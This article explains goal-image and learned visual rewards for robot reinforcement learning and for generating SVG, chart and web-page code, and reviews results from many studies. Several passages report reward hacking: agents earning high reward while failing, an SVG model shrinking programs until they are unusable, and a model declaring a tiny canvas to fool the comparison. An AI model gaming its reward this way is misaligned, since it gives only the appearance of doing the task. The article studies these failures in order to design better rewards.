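Zhang and colleagues compared their reward with two models that estimate how much of a task is complete, ROBOMETER and Robo-Dopamine. Such estimates can stay high after a robot drops an object near its destination, because the scene still looks almost finished. On 400 recordings from a physical robot, their reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for ROBOMETER and 41% for Robo-Dopamine. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human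 demonstrations and all the failures came from a trained policy, so part of the 95% may reflect a difference between human and robot control.

The reward's success depended on how it used the prediction. When the researchers kept the same predictor but scored recordings by how well its generative model accounted for them, the chance of ranking a success above a failure fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

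Dream2Reward also worked for training agents from scratch. In two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, these agents succeeded almost every time. Agents trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task, and some exploited the reward, collecting high rewards while failing.

On a physical robot, the researchers used each reward to label 100 recorded attempts per task, then trained a second network on the labels to guide an existing policy. Over four tasks, the policy succeeded in 69 of 200 attempts with Dream2Reward, 56 with ROBOMETER, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 without guidance. Dream2Reward's lead over ROBOMETER could be due to chance, but its improvement over the unguided policy is too large for that.

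With this method, nobody has to complete the task first to photograph the result. But the reward isn't based on comparing the robot's view with a picture of the finished task, so a user who wants a cup in a particular place has to describe that place in words.

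## What one image leaves unsaid, and judges trained on many

Most of the failures so far came from measuring the distance to the goal image badly. But even a perfect measurement only helps if the image identifies the task in the first place. The argument that it does rests on three premises:

1. Success is visible.
2. The image shows which visible features matter.
3. One image can stand for every acceptable outcome.

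If all of these conditions hold, a robot has done the task exactly when its view matches the image in the features that matter. Opening a drawer comes close to meeting them, because anyone can see whether the drawer is open and one fully open drawer looks much like another, but many other household tasks do not.

### An oven, an arm and a shelf

Suppose a robot has to turn off an oven that has no indicator light, and the knob is out of the camera's view. A photograph of the oven looks the same whether it is on or off, so every comparator has to give both states the same score. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own image-based reward in *Rewarding DINO*. They add that it undermines the guarantee behind potential-based shaping, which requires a potential that depends on the true state of the world. A second camera would help if it showed the knob. The heat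 inside the oven would remain invisible, but a program that watches the whole attempt could at least check that the robot turned the knob to zero.

Images can also contain information that a hand-written reward leaves out. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. When they gave it only the gripper's position and a hand-written reward for reaching a target position, the gripper went straight to the target without draping the cloth. The gripper's coordinates did not include the state of the cloth, which was visible to a camera.

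Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf, and the goal photograph shows the cup in place with the robot's arm still beside it. The photograph doesn't indicate that the cup's position matters and the arm's pose is incidental. With the distances that Sakib and colleagues measured, a robot that copies the pose but leaves the cup on the table may well score higher than one that places the cup and withdraws its arm. A designer can crop the photograph to the cup, as with the window goals of 2016, but must first decide that the cup is what matters.

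The cup may also stand anywhere on the shelf. Suppose the photograph shows it at the left end, and a comparator perfectly measures only the cup's distance from that spot. A cup 60 cm further along the shelf then scores lower than one on a table 40 cm below the spot, although only the first is on the shelf. A better encoder can't fix this, because the distances are correct. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a bookshelf with several empty slots. They argue that a robot with one goal image would always carry its book to the pictured slot, wherever it started.

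### Conditions on the way to the goal

A robot rewarded for matching a picture of a full cup on the shelf loses reward if it arrives with an empty cup, but not if it splashes some coffee on the floor on the way, outside the camera's view.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, distinguish events that an agent has to bring about once from conditions that it has to maintain throughout. Let pₜ be the probability that an event, such as the cup being on the shelf, holds at step t. The probability that it holds at every step is

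p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

and the probability that it holds at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T).

Suppose a steady attempt has the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and a late attempt has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. The steady attempt is more likely to maintain the event (0.125 against 0.01), but the late attempt is more likely to bring it about at least once (0.99 against 0.875).

The logarithm of the first formula is the sum of log pₜ over all steps, so an agent can maximise it by ordinary reinforcement learning with log pₜ as the reward. The second formula needs a different calculation. Fu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same for both, but its closest approach was 0.25 for the agent that had to hit the target once and 0.36 for the agent rewarded at every step.

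The cup reaching the shelf is an event to bring about, and not spilling is a condition to maintain. Fu and colleagues tested these kinds of requirement separately, but a robot could in principle have both. Someone would then have to define two events, each with a formula or a set of images, so a single picture would no longer be enough.

### Five images of success

One way to address these problems is to supply several examples of success, as Sermanet and colleagues did with videos. Five photographs might show the cup at five places on the shelf with the arm in five poses. But the photographs will also share accidental features, such as being taken in daylight.

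Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, prepare a goal classifier in advance by training it on many related tasks. The preparation repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task and draw a few of its success images.
2. Adjust the network's weights slightly so that it gives these images higher scores.
3. Test the adjusted network on other images of the same task, including failures.
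4. Change the weights from which the adjustment started, so that the test would have gone better.

This is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn a new goal. For a new task, a user supplies five success images and no failure images, and the program adjusts the network once.

In one experiment, a simulated gripper had to arrange a rope of pearls into the shape shown in five images. The researchers aligned the centres of the final and target ropes, then measured the average distance between corresponding pearls. The table gives the results over 30 shapes.

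| Reward | Median error | Range for the middle half of the shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from five images | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Distance in an autoencoder's embedding | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| True positions of the pearls | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The pixel and autoencoder rewards also had all five images and used the nearest one. The comparison still favours the classifier somewhat, because the error measure ignores where the rope lies on the table, as the classifier had learned to do. Pixel distance penalises a rope with the right shape if it lies in a different place from the rope in the image. In a second experiment, an agent had to walk up to an object in a simulated room. It succeeded in 78% of 45 attempts with the classifier, 44% with the autoencoder and 33% with pixel distance.

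Five images are enough only because somebody had already prepared thousands of others for training. The rope classifier trained on 11,800 images covering 360 shapes. A similar classifier, for a physical robot that arranged pairs of objects, trained on 5,490 labelled images covering 122 arrangements.

Xie and colleagues also decided in advance what the network should ignore. For each shape, they varied the rope's colour and position among the success images, and they placed the physical robot's arm at random in every picture. A hand-written reward would express these decisions in a readable formula, but here they are implicit in the training images. A user who wanted the arm in a particular pose would have trouble conveying that with five photographs.

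On most of the rope shapes where the agent did poorly, it still earned high rewards, because it had found arrangements that the classifier wrongly scored as successes.

### Training the classifier on the agent's own attempts

A common way to turn a goal classifier into a reward is

r = log p(success | observation).

The reward is −4.6 for a probability of 0.01, −2.3 for 0.1 and 0 for 1. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore adds as much reward as going from 0.1 to 1, so the reward can guide an agent that is still far from the goal. Xie and colleagues more cautiously used the probability itself as the reward, and replaced it with 0 whenever it was below a threshold.

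A fixed classifier is easy to fool because its training images cover only some of the views an agent can produce. Suppose every photograph of an open drawer has a dark area where the interior shows, and no photograph of a closed drawer does. A network could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting a dark area. A robot trained on the network's score might then hold its black gripper close to the camera and receive nearly the full reward. The failure images don't include that view, but an agent that tries thousands of movements and repeats whatever scores well is likely to find it.

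Fu and colleagues respond by training the classifier and the policy together, a method they call VICE. The program repeatedly collects observations with the current policy, trains the classifier to separate the user's success examples from those observations, and uses the updated classifier to improve the policy. All of the policy's observations count as failures, so if the robot starts to cover the camera, the dark views enter the failure set and their score drops.

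The next table gives the final distance to the goal on three simulated tasks when the agent's reward at every step was log p. The fixed classifier was trained with failure examples from a random policy. The last column shows results for an agent that received a reward of 1 when it was truly in the goal region and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
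| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a place on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object to a place | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. VICE did better than the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because the true signal gives no guidance until the agent reaches the goal region. On the pushing task, VICE came close to a hand-written reward that used the positions of the arm and the object. These results used 1,000 success examples for the maze, 500 for walking and 10,000 for pushing. The walking task also used coordinates and joint angles instead of images.

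### When successes count as failures

Labelling everything the policy does as a failure is reasonable at the start, when the policy nearly always fails. Once it begins to succeed, its successes are labelled as failures too.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of draws from the success set and the failure set. Let a be the share of the success set that a particular view makes up, and b its share of the failure set. The best output for that view is

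a/(a + b).

With 80 success photographs and 6,200 images from the policy, a view that appears once in each set should score 0.99. If the policy learns to produce this view 78 times, the view makes up about the same share of both sets and its score falls to 0.5. At 310 times, the score falls to 0.2. A view of real success therefore scores lower as the robot gets better at producing it.

VICE's actual classifier corrects for how likely the policy was to choose its action. In theory, this lets the program recover the right probabilities once training has converged. But it doesn't help with a success that is missing from the user's examples, such as a mug on its coaster with the handle turned a new way. Because that image never appears in the success set, training pushes its score towards zero. Networks give similar images similar scores, which reduces the effect, but a network can also memorise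 a small set of photographs and reject everything else. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically used about 50,000 success examples when the observations were images.

Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 photographs by occasionally asking a person for a label. At fixed intervals, the program picks the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks the person whether it shows success. If the person says yes, the image joins the success set. If the person says no, it stays in the failure set. In the calculation above, adding an image of a success the user had not photographed would raise its share of the success set from zero to one in 81, and its score could rise to 0.99. Asking about the highest-scoring images worked better than asking about those the classifier was least certain about, presumably because an agent exploits the false successes.

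They also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Without these blends, the classifier's output may jump from near 0 to near 1, which gives the agent little guidance on either side of the jump.

The researchers tested the method on a physical Sawyer arm with 84-by-84-pixel camera images as its only observations. Each figure is the success rate over ten trials.

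| Task | VICE with human answers | Human answers only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

For each task, the robot practised for 90 minutes to four hours and asked people to label 25 to 75 of its images, less than half a percent of the total. In the bookshelf task, it usually chose the slot nearest to where it started, which a single goal image would not have allowed.

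This meets the access claim, since the reward uses no internal variables, but not the tuning claim, because each new task needs its own photographs and classifier, and a person to answer questions during training.

### Judges that read an instruction

The instruction "Put the cup anywhere on the shelf without spilling" specifies several things that photographs don't. This is a reason to use a visual reward model, which scores images or video of an attempt against an instruction, sometimes with reference images. If the model receives the whole video, it can in principle detect a spill along the way.

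*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) both adapted Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept a goal image in the input. Krack and colleagues built a much smaller model, Rewarding DINO. The four models differ in their inputs, outputs and sources of training labels.

| Model | Input besides the instruction | Output | Source of the labels |
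|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Video of an attempt | Score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt | Instructions rewritten by language models; human scores |
| Robometer | One or two videos | Progress and probability of success at each frame; which video is better | Order of frames; which attempts succeeded |
| Robo-Dopamine | Start and goal images, plus views before and after a change | Progress made or lost between the two views | Key moments marked by people |
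| Rewarding DINO | Two camera images | One number | Hand-written rewards in a simulator |

A judge has to recognise failure, but large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues create failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video is a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Language models write the new instructions and assign the scores, and another check discards doubtful examples. The researchers also add attempts from RoboArena, where people scored robots that sometimes failed. This gives 45,072 training examples.

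On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels, the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini was next at 0.691, and the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward came fourth at 0.845. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better than RoboReward. The smaller version's error rose to 1.45 when it was trained without the artificial failures.

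An average error of 0.665 is large for deciding whether a task is finished, because only one point on the benchmark's scale separates a result that meets every requirement (5) from one that misses a minor requirement (4). Accuracy also varies a lot between robots, and the larger version was off by 1.39 on one set of recordings from a two-armed robot. A user with a new task only has to supply a sentence, but can't easily predict how reliable the score will be. Most of the training labels came from other language models, and people checked only the test examples.

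### Comparing attempts

Like Edwards and Isbell, Liang and colleagues label the frames of a successful demonstration by their place in the video, so eight frames get the labels 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. But a failed attempt is still easy to rank below a successful one, so Liang and colleagues also train Robometer to pick the better of two videos.

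Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one, and the model learns to score the mismatched video as showing no progress at any frame. The rest contain a demonstration and a copy that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The full training set has over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot.

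Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured whether its progress estimate rises steadily through successful videos, and whether its final scores correctly rank failed, partly successful and fully successful attempts at the same task. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Training | Rise during successful videos | Order of attempts |
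|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes, while the second doubles. If there are no ties, a value of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. A model can track progress through a successful attempt almost perfectly and still be poor at telling success from failure. This weakens the evidence for any visual reward tested mainly by whether it rises during demonstrations.

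The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47 at ranking attempts. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage seems to come from both its larger dataset and its training method. Both models were accurate enough to improve policies on physical robots, but Robometer still ranks roughly one pair in five incorrectly. Because it was trained on a million recordings, it is also hard for a user to find out why it ranks one attempt above another.

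### Keeping the goal image as a reference

Robo-Dopamine is closer to the original idea of a goal image. It receives pictures of the start and the goal, and judges how far the robot moved between a "before" view and an "after" view. Tan and colleagues define the correct answer relative to what remains. Let Φ be progress on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot goes from Φ₁ to a higher value Φ₂, the answer is

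(Φ₂ − Φ₁)/(1 − Φ₁),

and if it falls back, the answer is

(Φ₂ − Φ₁)/Φ₁.

On the relative scale, a change from 0.5 to 0.75 counts as 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining distance. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as −0.5 because it loses half of the progress so far. This keeps errors within bounds when the program adds up many small changes. If progress is at 0.9, an estimated gain of 0.2 would raise it to an impossible 1.1 on the plain scale, but only to 0.92 on the relative scale.

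Small errors can still accumulate, so the program also estimates progress by comparing the current view directly with the start and with the goal, and averages the three results. Disagreement between the start and goal comparisons can also indicate an unfamiliar view. If one gives a progress estimate of 0.3 and the other 0.9, at least one must be wrong, and an optional check keeps the new estimate closer to the previous one.

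Tan and colleagues tested the model on 180 attempts by physical robots to stack blocks, fold a T-shirt or clear a desk. The model classified each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure. It was right 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one, the same as GPT-5. More views therefore help with the visibility problem, at least when the robot's hand hides the object from one of the cameras.

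To train a policy, they used progress as the potential in potential-based shaping and added a reward of 1 for finishing. They argue that rewarding plain increases in progress can lead a robot to stop at a good but unfinished stage. Suppose a robot holds a peg over a hole at a progress of 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it is equally likely to finish, which adds 0.1, or to drop the peg, which takes it back to 0.3. Trying lowers its progress by 0.25 on average, so a robot that can't recover from a drop does better to keep holding the peg. With the shaped reward, the shaping terms cancel over a long enough attempt, and the chance of earning the 1 for finishing makes trying worthwhile. On three tasks, replacing the shaped reward with plain increases in progress lowered the success rate from 85% to 41%.

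However, the program counts the robot as finished when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the estimate is 0.95 for a cup beside the shelf, the best policy is to put the cup there.

On eight tasks with physical robots, policies trained with this reward succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a method that rewarded only success. In simulation the gap was much smaller, 81.0% against 79.9%, although the shaped reward needed fewer attempts.

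This judge requires more human work than the others. Its training data covers about 3,400 hours and more than 100,000 recordings, and people marked the key moments that divide a task into stages. Adapting the model to each new task also requires a demonstration. Without this adaptation, success on the three tasks fell from 85% to 63%.

### Learning a formula from pictures

Krack and colleagues take their labels from the hand-written rewards that goal images were supposed to replace. They collected views from 24 simulated tasks together with the reward that the simulator computed for each. Rewarding DINO passes two camera images through DINOv3, a successor to the DINO encoders described earlier, and passes the instruction through a small language encoder. Both encoders stay fixed. A small additional network combines their outputs into a score s, and learns from pairs of views of the same task.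 If the simulator's reward is higher for the first view than for the second, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/τ)),

where τ is 2. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the first score rises above the second. Only the order matters, so tasks whose formulas use different scales can share one model.

On new recordings of the training tasks, the model put more than 80% of pairs in the right order when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. When the researchers left closing a drawer out of training but kept opening one, the model ordered 51% of drawer-closing pairs correctly, barely better than chance and down from 93%. They attribute much of the drop to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is 0 for almost everything a random policy does, so the order depends on tiny differences. On expert recordings alone, the rank correlation fell less,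 from 0.94 to 0.72.

The finished model needs no internal variables, so the access claim holds when a robot uses it. But someone had to write the formulas and run a simulator that could compute them, and the model inherits any errors in those formulas. A task that is hard to capture in a formula, such as folding origami, may have no labels to learn from.

An advantage of this approach is that the score doesn't depend on how one person did the task. In one expert recording, the arm first moved away from the object it had to close. A model that learns progress from the order of frames would reward that detour. Rewarding DINO's score fell during the detour and peaked when the arm finished the task.

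The simulator's formula also let the researchers check how far to trust the score. After calibration, they could convert the difference between two scores into a probability that one view is better than the other. These probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, or 0.1 percentage points with a more flexible calibration. When they moved the model to a physical robot picking up a cube, they had no such formula and could only plot the predicted rewards and judge by eye whether they looked right.

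## Rewarding code by comparing its rendered output with a target image

Writing code that reproduces a picture meets all three premises: nearly everything that counts as success is visible, every visible feature matters, and only one result is correct. For example, a vision-language model receives an image of an icon and writes a program to draw it. A renderer turns the program into pixels, and a comparator scores the result against the original. The original is both the model's input and the goal image, so nobody has to find or take another picture. Nothing blocks the view either, as a robot's arm can in physical tasks.

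A reference program for the icon is often available in training, but comparing the model's program with it directly is unreliable because many programs draw the same picture. In SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a common format for icons and illustrations, a red disc can be one circle command or a path made of four curves. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference program token by token, where a token is a short piece of text. If the reference uses the circle command, this training penalises the four curves even though they draw the same disc. It also treats a wrong digit in a coordinate as one wrong token, even if that digit moves the disc across the canvas. Comparing the rendered pictures instead gives the four curves full credit and penalises the misplaced disc.

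### Pixels, embeddings and length

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, started with models fine-tuned on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG programs. The model then writes 64 programs for each target image, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. All the systems in this section use this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each program earns a single reward once it is complete, and only differences within a group matter, so whether the rewards are positive or negative has no effect.

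The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The first compares pixels, after shifting and scaling the values in each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This term is 1 − D, limited to the range from −1 to 1, where D is the mean squared difference between the scaled images.

The scaling prevents large plain areas from hiding an error. If the model draws the white square, which is three pixels wide, in the wrong place on a black 64-by-64 grid, at most 18 of 4,096 pixels are wrong. Without scaling, D would be 0.004 and the reward 0.996, which is almost perfect. After scaling, D equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two images. The reward is then 0.33 when the square is one pixel off, −0.34 at two pixels and −1 at three or more.

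The reward is still flat beyond three pixels, so Rodriguez and colleagues add a version that compares only the edges in the two images. It first thickens and blurs the edges so that nearby shapes overlap.

The next term uses DreamSim, a comparator that combines embeddings from DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP. It is meant to preserve what the picture shows, since a program can get most pixels right and still produce something hard to recognise. (The paper prints this reward as 1 − 2 × sim, which rewards resemblance only if sim is a distance.)

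The last term discourages long programs. If L is the program's length in tokens and L* the reference program's length, the term is

1 − (max(0, L − L*/2)/L*)²,

again limited to the range from −1 to 1. A program half as long as the reference gets 1, one of the same length gets 0.75, and one twice as long gets −1. Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat a drawing command until they run out of tokens, and this term makes that costly. But L* comes from the reference program, so the full reward already needs a number that the target image doesn't contain.

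In some runs, the model exploited flaws in this reward by writing shorter and shorter programs until they were unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues say the length term kept rising as programs shrank below half the reference length, but the formula they print is flat there. More likely, the term first pushed the model towards shorter programs and then did nothing to stop them from shrinking further. Giving the term a small weight at first and raising it later worked better.

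A second fault was that the reward originally compared the two images at the canvas size declared by the SVG program. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, so the renderer shrank both images until there was almost no detail left to compare. Rendering every program at the target's size solved this.

### Gains, and how little the choice of comparator mattered

The researchers tested the models on 500 complex images, and for each image they kept the program with the lowest pixel error out of five. The table compares their larger model with two conventional methods, VTracer and LIVE. VTracer traces the outlines in an image, and LIVE adjusts shapes step by step to reduce the pixel error.

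| Method | Pixel error | DINO similarity | Tokens beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 8.60 | 93.0 | 2,800 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 4.01 | 96.3 | 248 |
| VTracer | 4.25 | 95.8 | 12,900 |
| LIVE | 2.22 | 93.5 | 18,300 |

Reinforcement learning halved the pixel error and removed most of the excess code. It worked much less well on a model that had not been fine-tuned first, with a final error of about 14. That fits the flat stretch in the pixel term, which gives little guidance to a model whose shapes rarely overlap the target's.

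To compare the terms, Rodriguez and colleagues trained a smaller model with different rewards. Its DINO similarity before this training was 92.6.

| Reward | Pixel error | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 |
| Pixels and edge pixels | 4.50 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 96.00 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 96.00 |

The paper describes DreamSim on its own as performing poorly, but the differences between rewards are small compared with the gain from every reward. After fine-tuning, most programs are probably close enough to the target that the comparators largely agree on which are better. The ablation doesn't report code length, so it can't show how much the length term helped.

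The measures disagreed on a set of simple line icons that the larger model had not trained on. DINO similarity improved from 85.2 to 90.0, but pixel error worsened from 6.16 to 7.38. These icons are thin black lines on white, so if a line is slightly out of place, almost all of its pixels are wrong.

### A wrong chart with a similarity above 0.99

A small shift that hardly matters in an icon can change the data in a chart. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's attempt to reproduce a bubble chart. The copy had errors in its vertical axis, colour scale and bubble positions, yet its DINO similarity to the original was above 0.99.

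This can happen because DINO learned by matching different crops of the same picture. An object's position and size change from crop to crop, so training makes the network's output less sensitive to those changes. This helps it recognise a dog anywhere in a photograph, but a bubble chart uses the position and size of each bubble to represent data.

GRPO compares programs for the same chart, so one similarity score can't settle whether DINO makes a bad reward. If the correct copy scores 0.998 and the wrong one 0.992, training can still favour the correct one. The researchers therefore trained some models with DINO similarity as the reward and others with a judge they had built. Each column in the table averages several measures, and higher is better.

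| Reward | Charts | Tables | SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Trained judge | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

On tables, both older rewards left the model below the supervised baseline of 76.8. The DINO reward made it much worse, because almost all the information in a table is text and a wrong digit changes the picture very little. The other reward, based on a measure called TEDS that compares the structure and content of the table's code, gave an average of 74.8. TEDS scores hardly improved in the tests, while errors in the text became more common.

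The DINO reward raised chart scores by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the judge, a better result than the paper's discussion suggests. Liu, Ding and colleagues call the gains illusory and attribute the plateau in the DINO reward during training to reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. But a plateau can also mean that the model has learned all it can from this reward. The judge's advantage was larger when training began with a model already specialised in writing such code, whose chart average rose from 67.4 to 72.5 with DINO and to 77.5 with the judge.

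Some of the improvement on charts also has little to do with the comparator, because more of the programs ran without an error after training. When the task was to reproduce a chart exactly, the share that ran rose from 82.2% for the starting model to 90.8% with the DINO reward and 92.5% with the judge.

### A judge that lists the differences

The judge is a visual reward model like those for robots, except that it compares two still images and lists their differences. It is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on about 340,000 pairs of images. To make these pairs, the researchers had language models introduce errors into correct programs and also collected mistakes that weaker models made on their own. GPT-5-mini then described the differences between the images in each pair.

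Each difference on the judge's list has a location and a severity from 1 to 3. Let S be the total severity for one program and M the highest total in the batch. If the program runs, its reward is

1 + (1 − S/M).

Suppose the judge finds a missing axis label (2) and a reversed trend (3), for a total of 5, and the worst program in the batch has a total of 10. The reward is then 1.5, compared with 2 for a perfect copy.

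The judge is unreliable. On 1,335 pairs with expert-checked labels, it scored 42 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented differences. The same model scored 5 before training, and the best other model tested scored 41. The judge's severity totals had a correlation of 0.58 with the correct ones. It was still a better reward than DINO similarity on all three tasks, perhaps because it responds to the right kinds of error.

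The list of differences is also useful after training. When the starting model received it and revised its chart code over three rounds, its average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as with reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with these revisions gave 81.1. When the starting model criticised its own charts instead, the average fell to 65.7, so the gain came from the judge's comments, not from extra attempts.

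Such feedback can also be a picture. In *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an SVG program, then receives the target, its own rendering and a heat map of the differences. It revises the program once, and the reward depends on the revised version. Without this step, the larger model's DINO similarity was 0.880 instead of 0.921. The goal image therefore guides the revision as well as providing the reward. A heat map would show a robot's errors less exactly, because a difference in the camera image may come from the arm or the lighting.

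### Ranking web pages against each other

A screenshot of a web page combines text, layout and pictures, and the same code can look different depending on the browser's settings and the available fonts. In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to judge how closely a rendered page matches the target. They found that when the model scores each page separately, its scores are noisy and change with the wording of the request, so they have it compare two pages at a time with the target.

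The reward works like a tournament. A page that fails to render gets −1. Every other page starts with 1 point and gains 1 for each page it beats and half a point for each tie. If four pages render, one that beats two others and ties with the third gets 3.5. When the task is to improve an existing page, a new version that the judge rates below the old one gets 0 and doesn't enter the tournament. The comparisons take only 2.2% of the training time, because writing and rendering the pages take much longer.

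GRPO already depends on differences within a group, so using a ranking loses only the size of those differences. A page that wins because one of its margins is slightly better gets as much credit as one that wins because the others are unreadable. The tournament also can't correct the judge's consistent errors. If the judge always misses wrong prices, adding comparisons won't penalize pages that have them.

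Yang and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones. But they rely mainly on scores from vision-language models for this evaluation too, arguing that these match human preferences better than CLIP scores do. If the scoring models used in training and testing miss the same errors, the results won't show those errors.

Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) checked a different system more independently in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*. They rewarded SVG programs by pixel error, then asked people to choose between pairs of results.

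### Scoring the drawing after every command

One score for a finished program doesn't show which parts of it were good. A program may draw a face perfectly and then put the hat in the wrong place, but ordinary GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. Kaduri and colleagues make use of the fact that an unfinished SVG program can usually be turned into a picture. After each drawing command, they add the missing closing tags, render the result and compare it with the target. If Fⱼ is the similarity after command j, the reward for that command is

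Δⱼ = Fⱼ − Fⱼ₋₁.

This rewards progress, like VIP's change in distance. A token also gets some credit for later commands, multiplied by 0.9 for each token in between, so a change 20 tokens later counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full value.

That discount can penalise a sensible plan. To draw a thin black ring, a program might draw a black disc and then a slightly smaller white disc on top. Suppose the black disc lowers the similarity from 0.5 to 0.2, and the white disc, 20 tokens later, raises it to 0.9. The end of the first command gets −0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7, or about −0.22, although the two commands together raise the similarity by 0.4. Counting later changes in full would solve this, but it worked less well overall. Kaduri and colleagues instead add the usual reward for the finished picture.

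They compared the rewards on a set of illustrations, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time.

| Reward | Pixel error | DINO similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 5.11 | 85.5 | 11,300 |
| Finished picture | 5.08 | 92.9 | 5,700 |
| Change after each command | 2.27 | 95.9 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 97.5 | 2,500 |

The reward for progress accounts for most of the improvement. People preferred the results of the combined reward to those of the finished-picture reward in 74% of comparisons, so the gains appear in human judgments as well as automatic measures. The results got steadily worse with less frequent rendering.

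The finished-picture reward hardly reduced the pixel error here, which is surprising because the same kind of reward had halved it for Rodriguez and colleagues. The two teams started from different models, and Kaduri and colleagues had to build their own version because the earlier system was not public. Their table is therefore good evidence about rewards within one set-up, but it doesn't show that a finished-picture reward can't work.

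The method requires that an unfinished program render into a meaningful image and that shapes stay in place once drawn. SVG and TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, meet both conditions. Robot tasks rarely do, because a robot may have to move a cup away from the shelf to make room for another object.

### What a matching picture hides

Two programs can produce identical pictures and still differ greatly in quality. LIVE and DiffVG both adjust shapes to reduce pixel error. In the comparison by Liu, Mao and colleagues, each had roughly a hundredth of RefineSVG's pixel error, but LIVE used about 73,000 tokens per image and DiffVG 268,000, compared with 634 for RefineSVG. The programs from LIVE and DiffVG consist of dense layers of small shapes that don't correspond to the parts of the object, so a designer who wanted to turn an apple's leaf yellow would have to find all the fragments that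 make up the leaf.

A model trained on pictures alone doesn't necessarily write excess code. In the work of Kaduri and colleagues, programs became much shorter even though the reward has no term for length. Some of the excess code from fine-tuned models probably comes from loops and misplaced shapes, which also spoil the picture and so lower the reward. Other extra code improves the picture slightly or leaves it unchanged, so a reward based only on the picture doesn't encourage the model to remove it. Liu, Mao and colleagues observed that their model tended to pile up redundant shapes during reinforcement learning.

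They therefore also include a length term, which gives full credit to programs up to 1.5 times as long as the reference, half credit at 2.25 times and none at 3 times or more. Unlike Rodriguez and colleagues' term, it gives no extra reward for writing less code than the reference. The rest of the reward comes from DINOv2 similarity and from e^(−3 × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. The exponential term has the same form as the 2016 reward.

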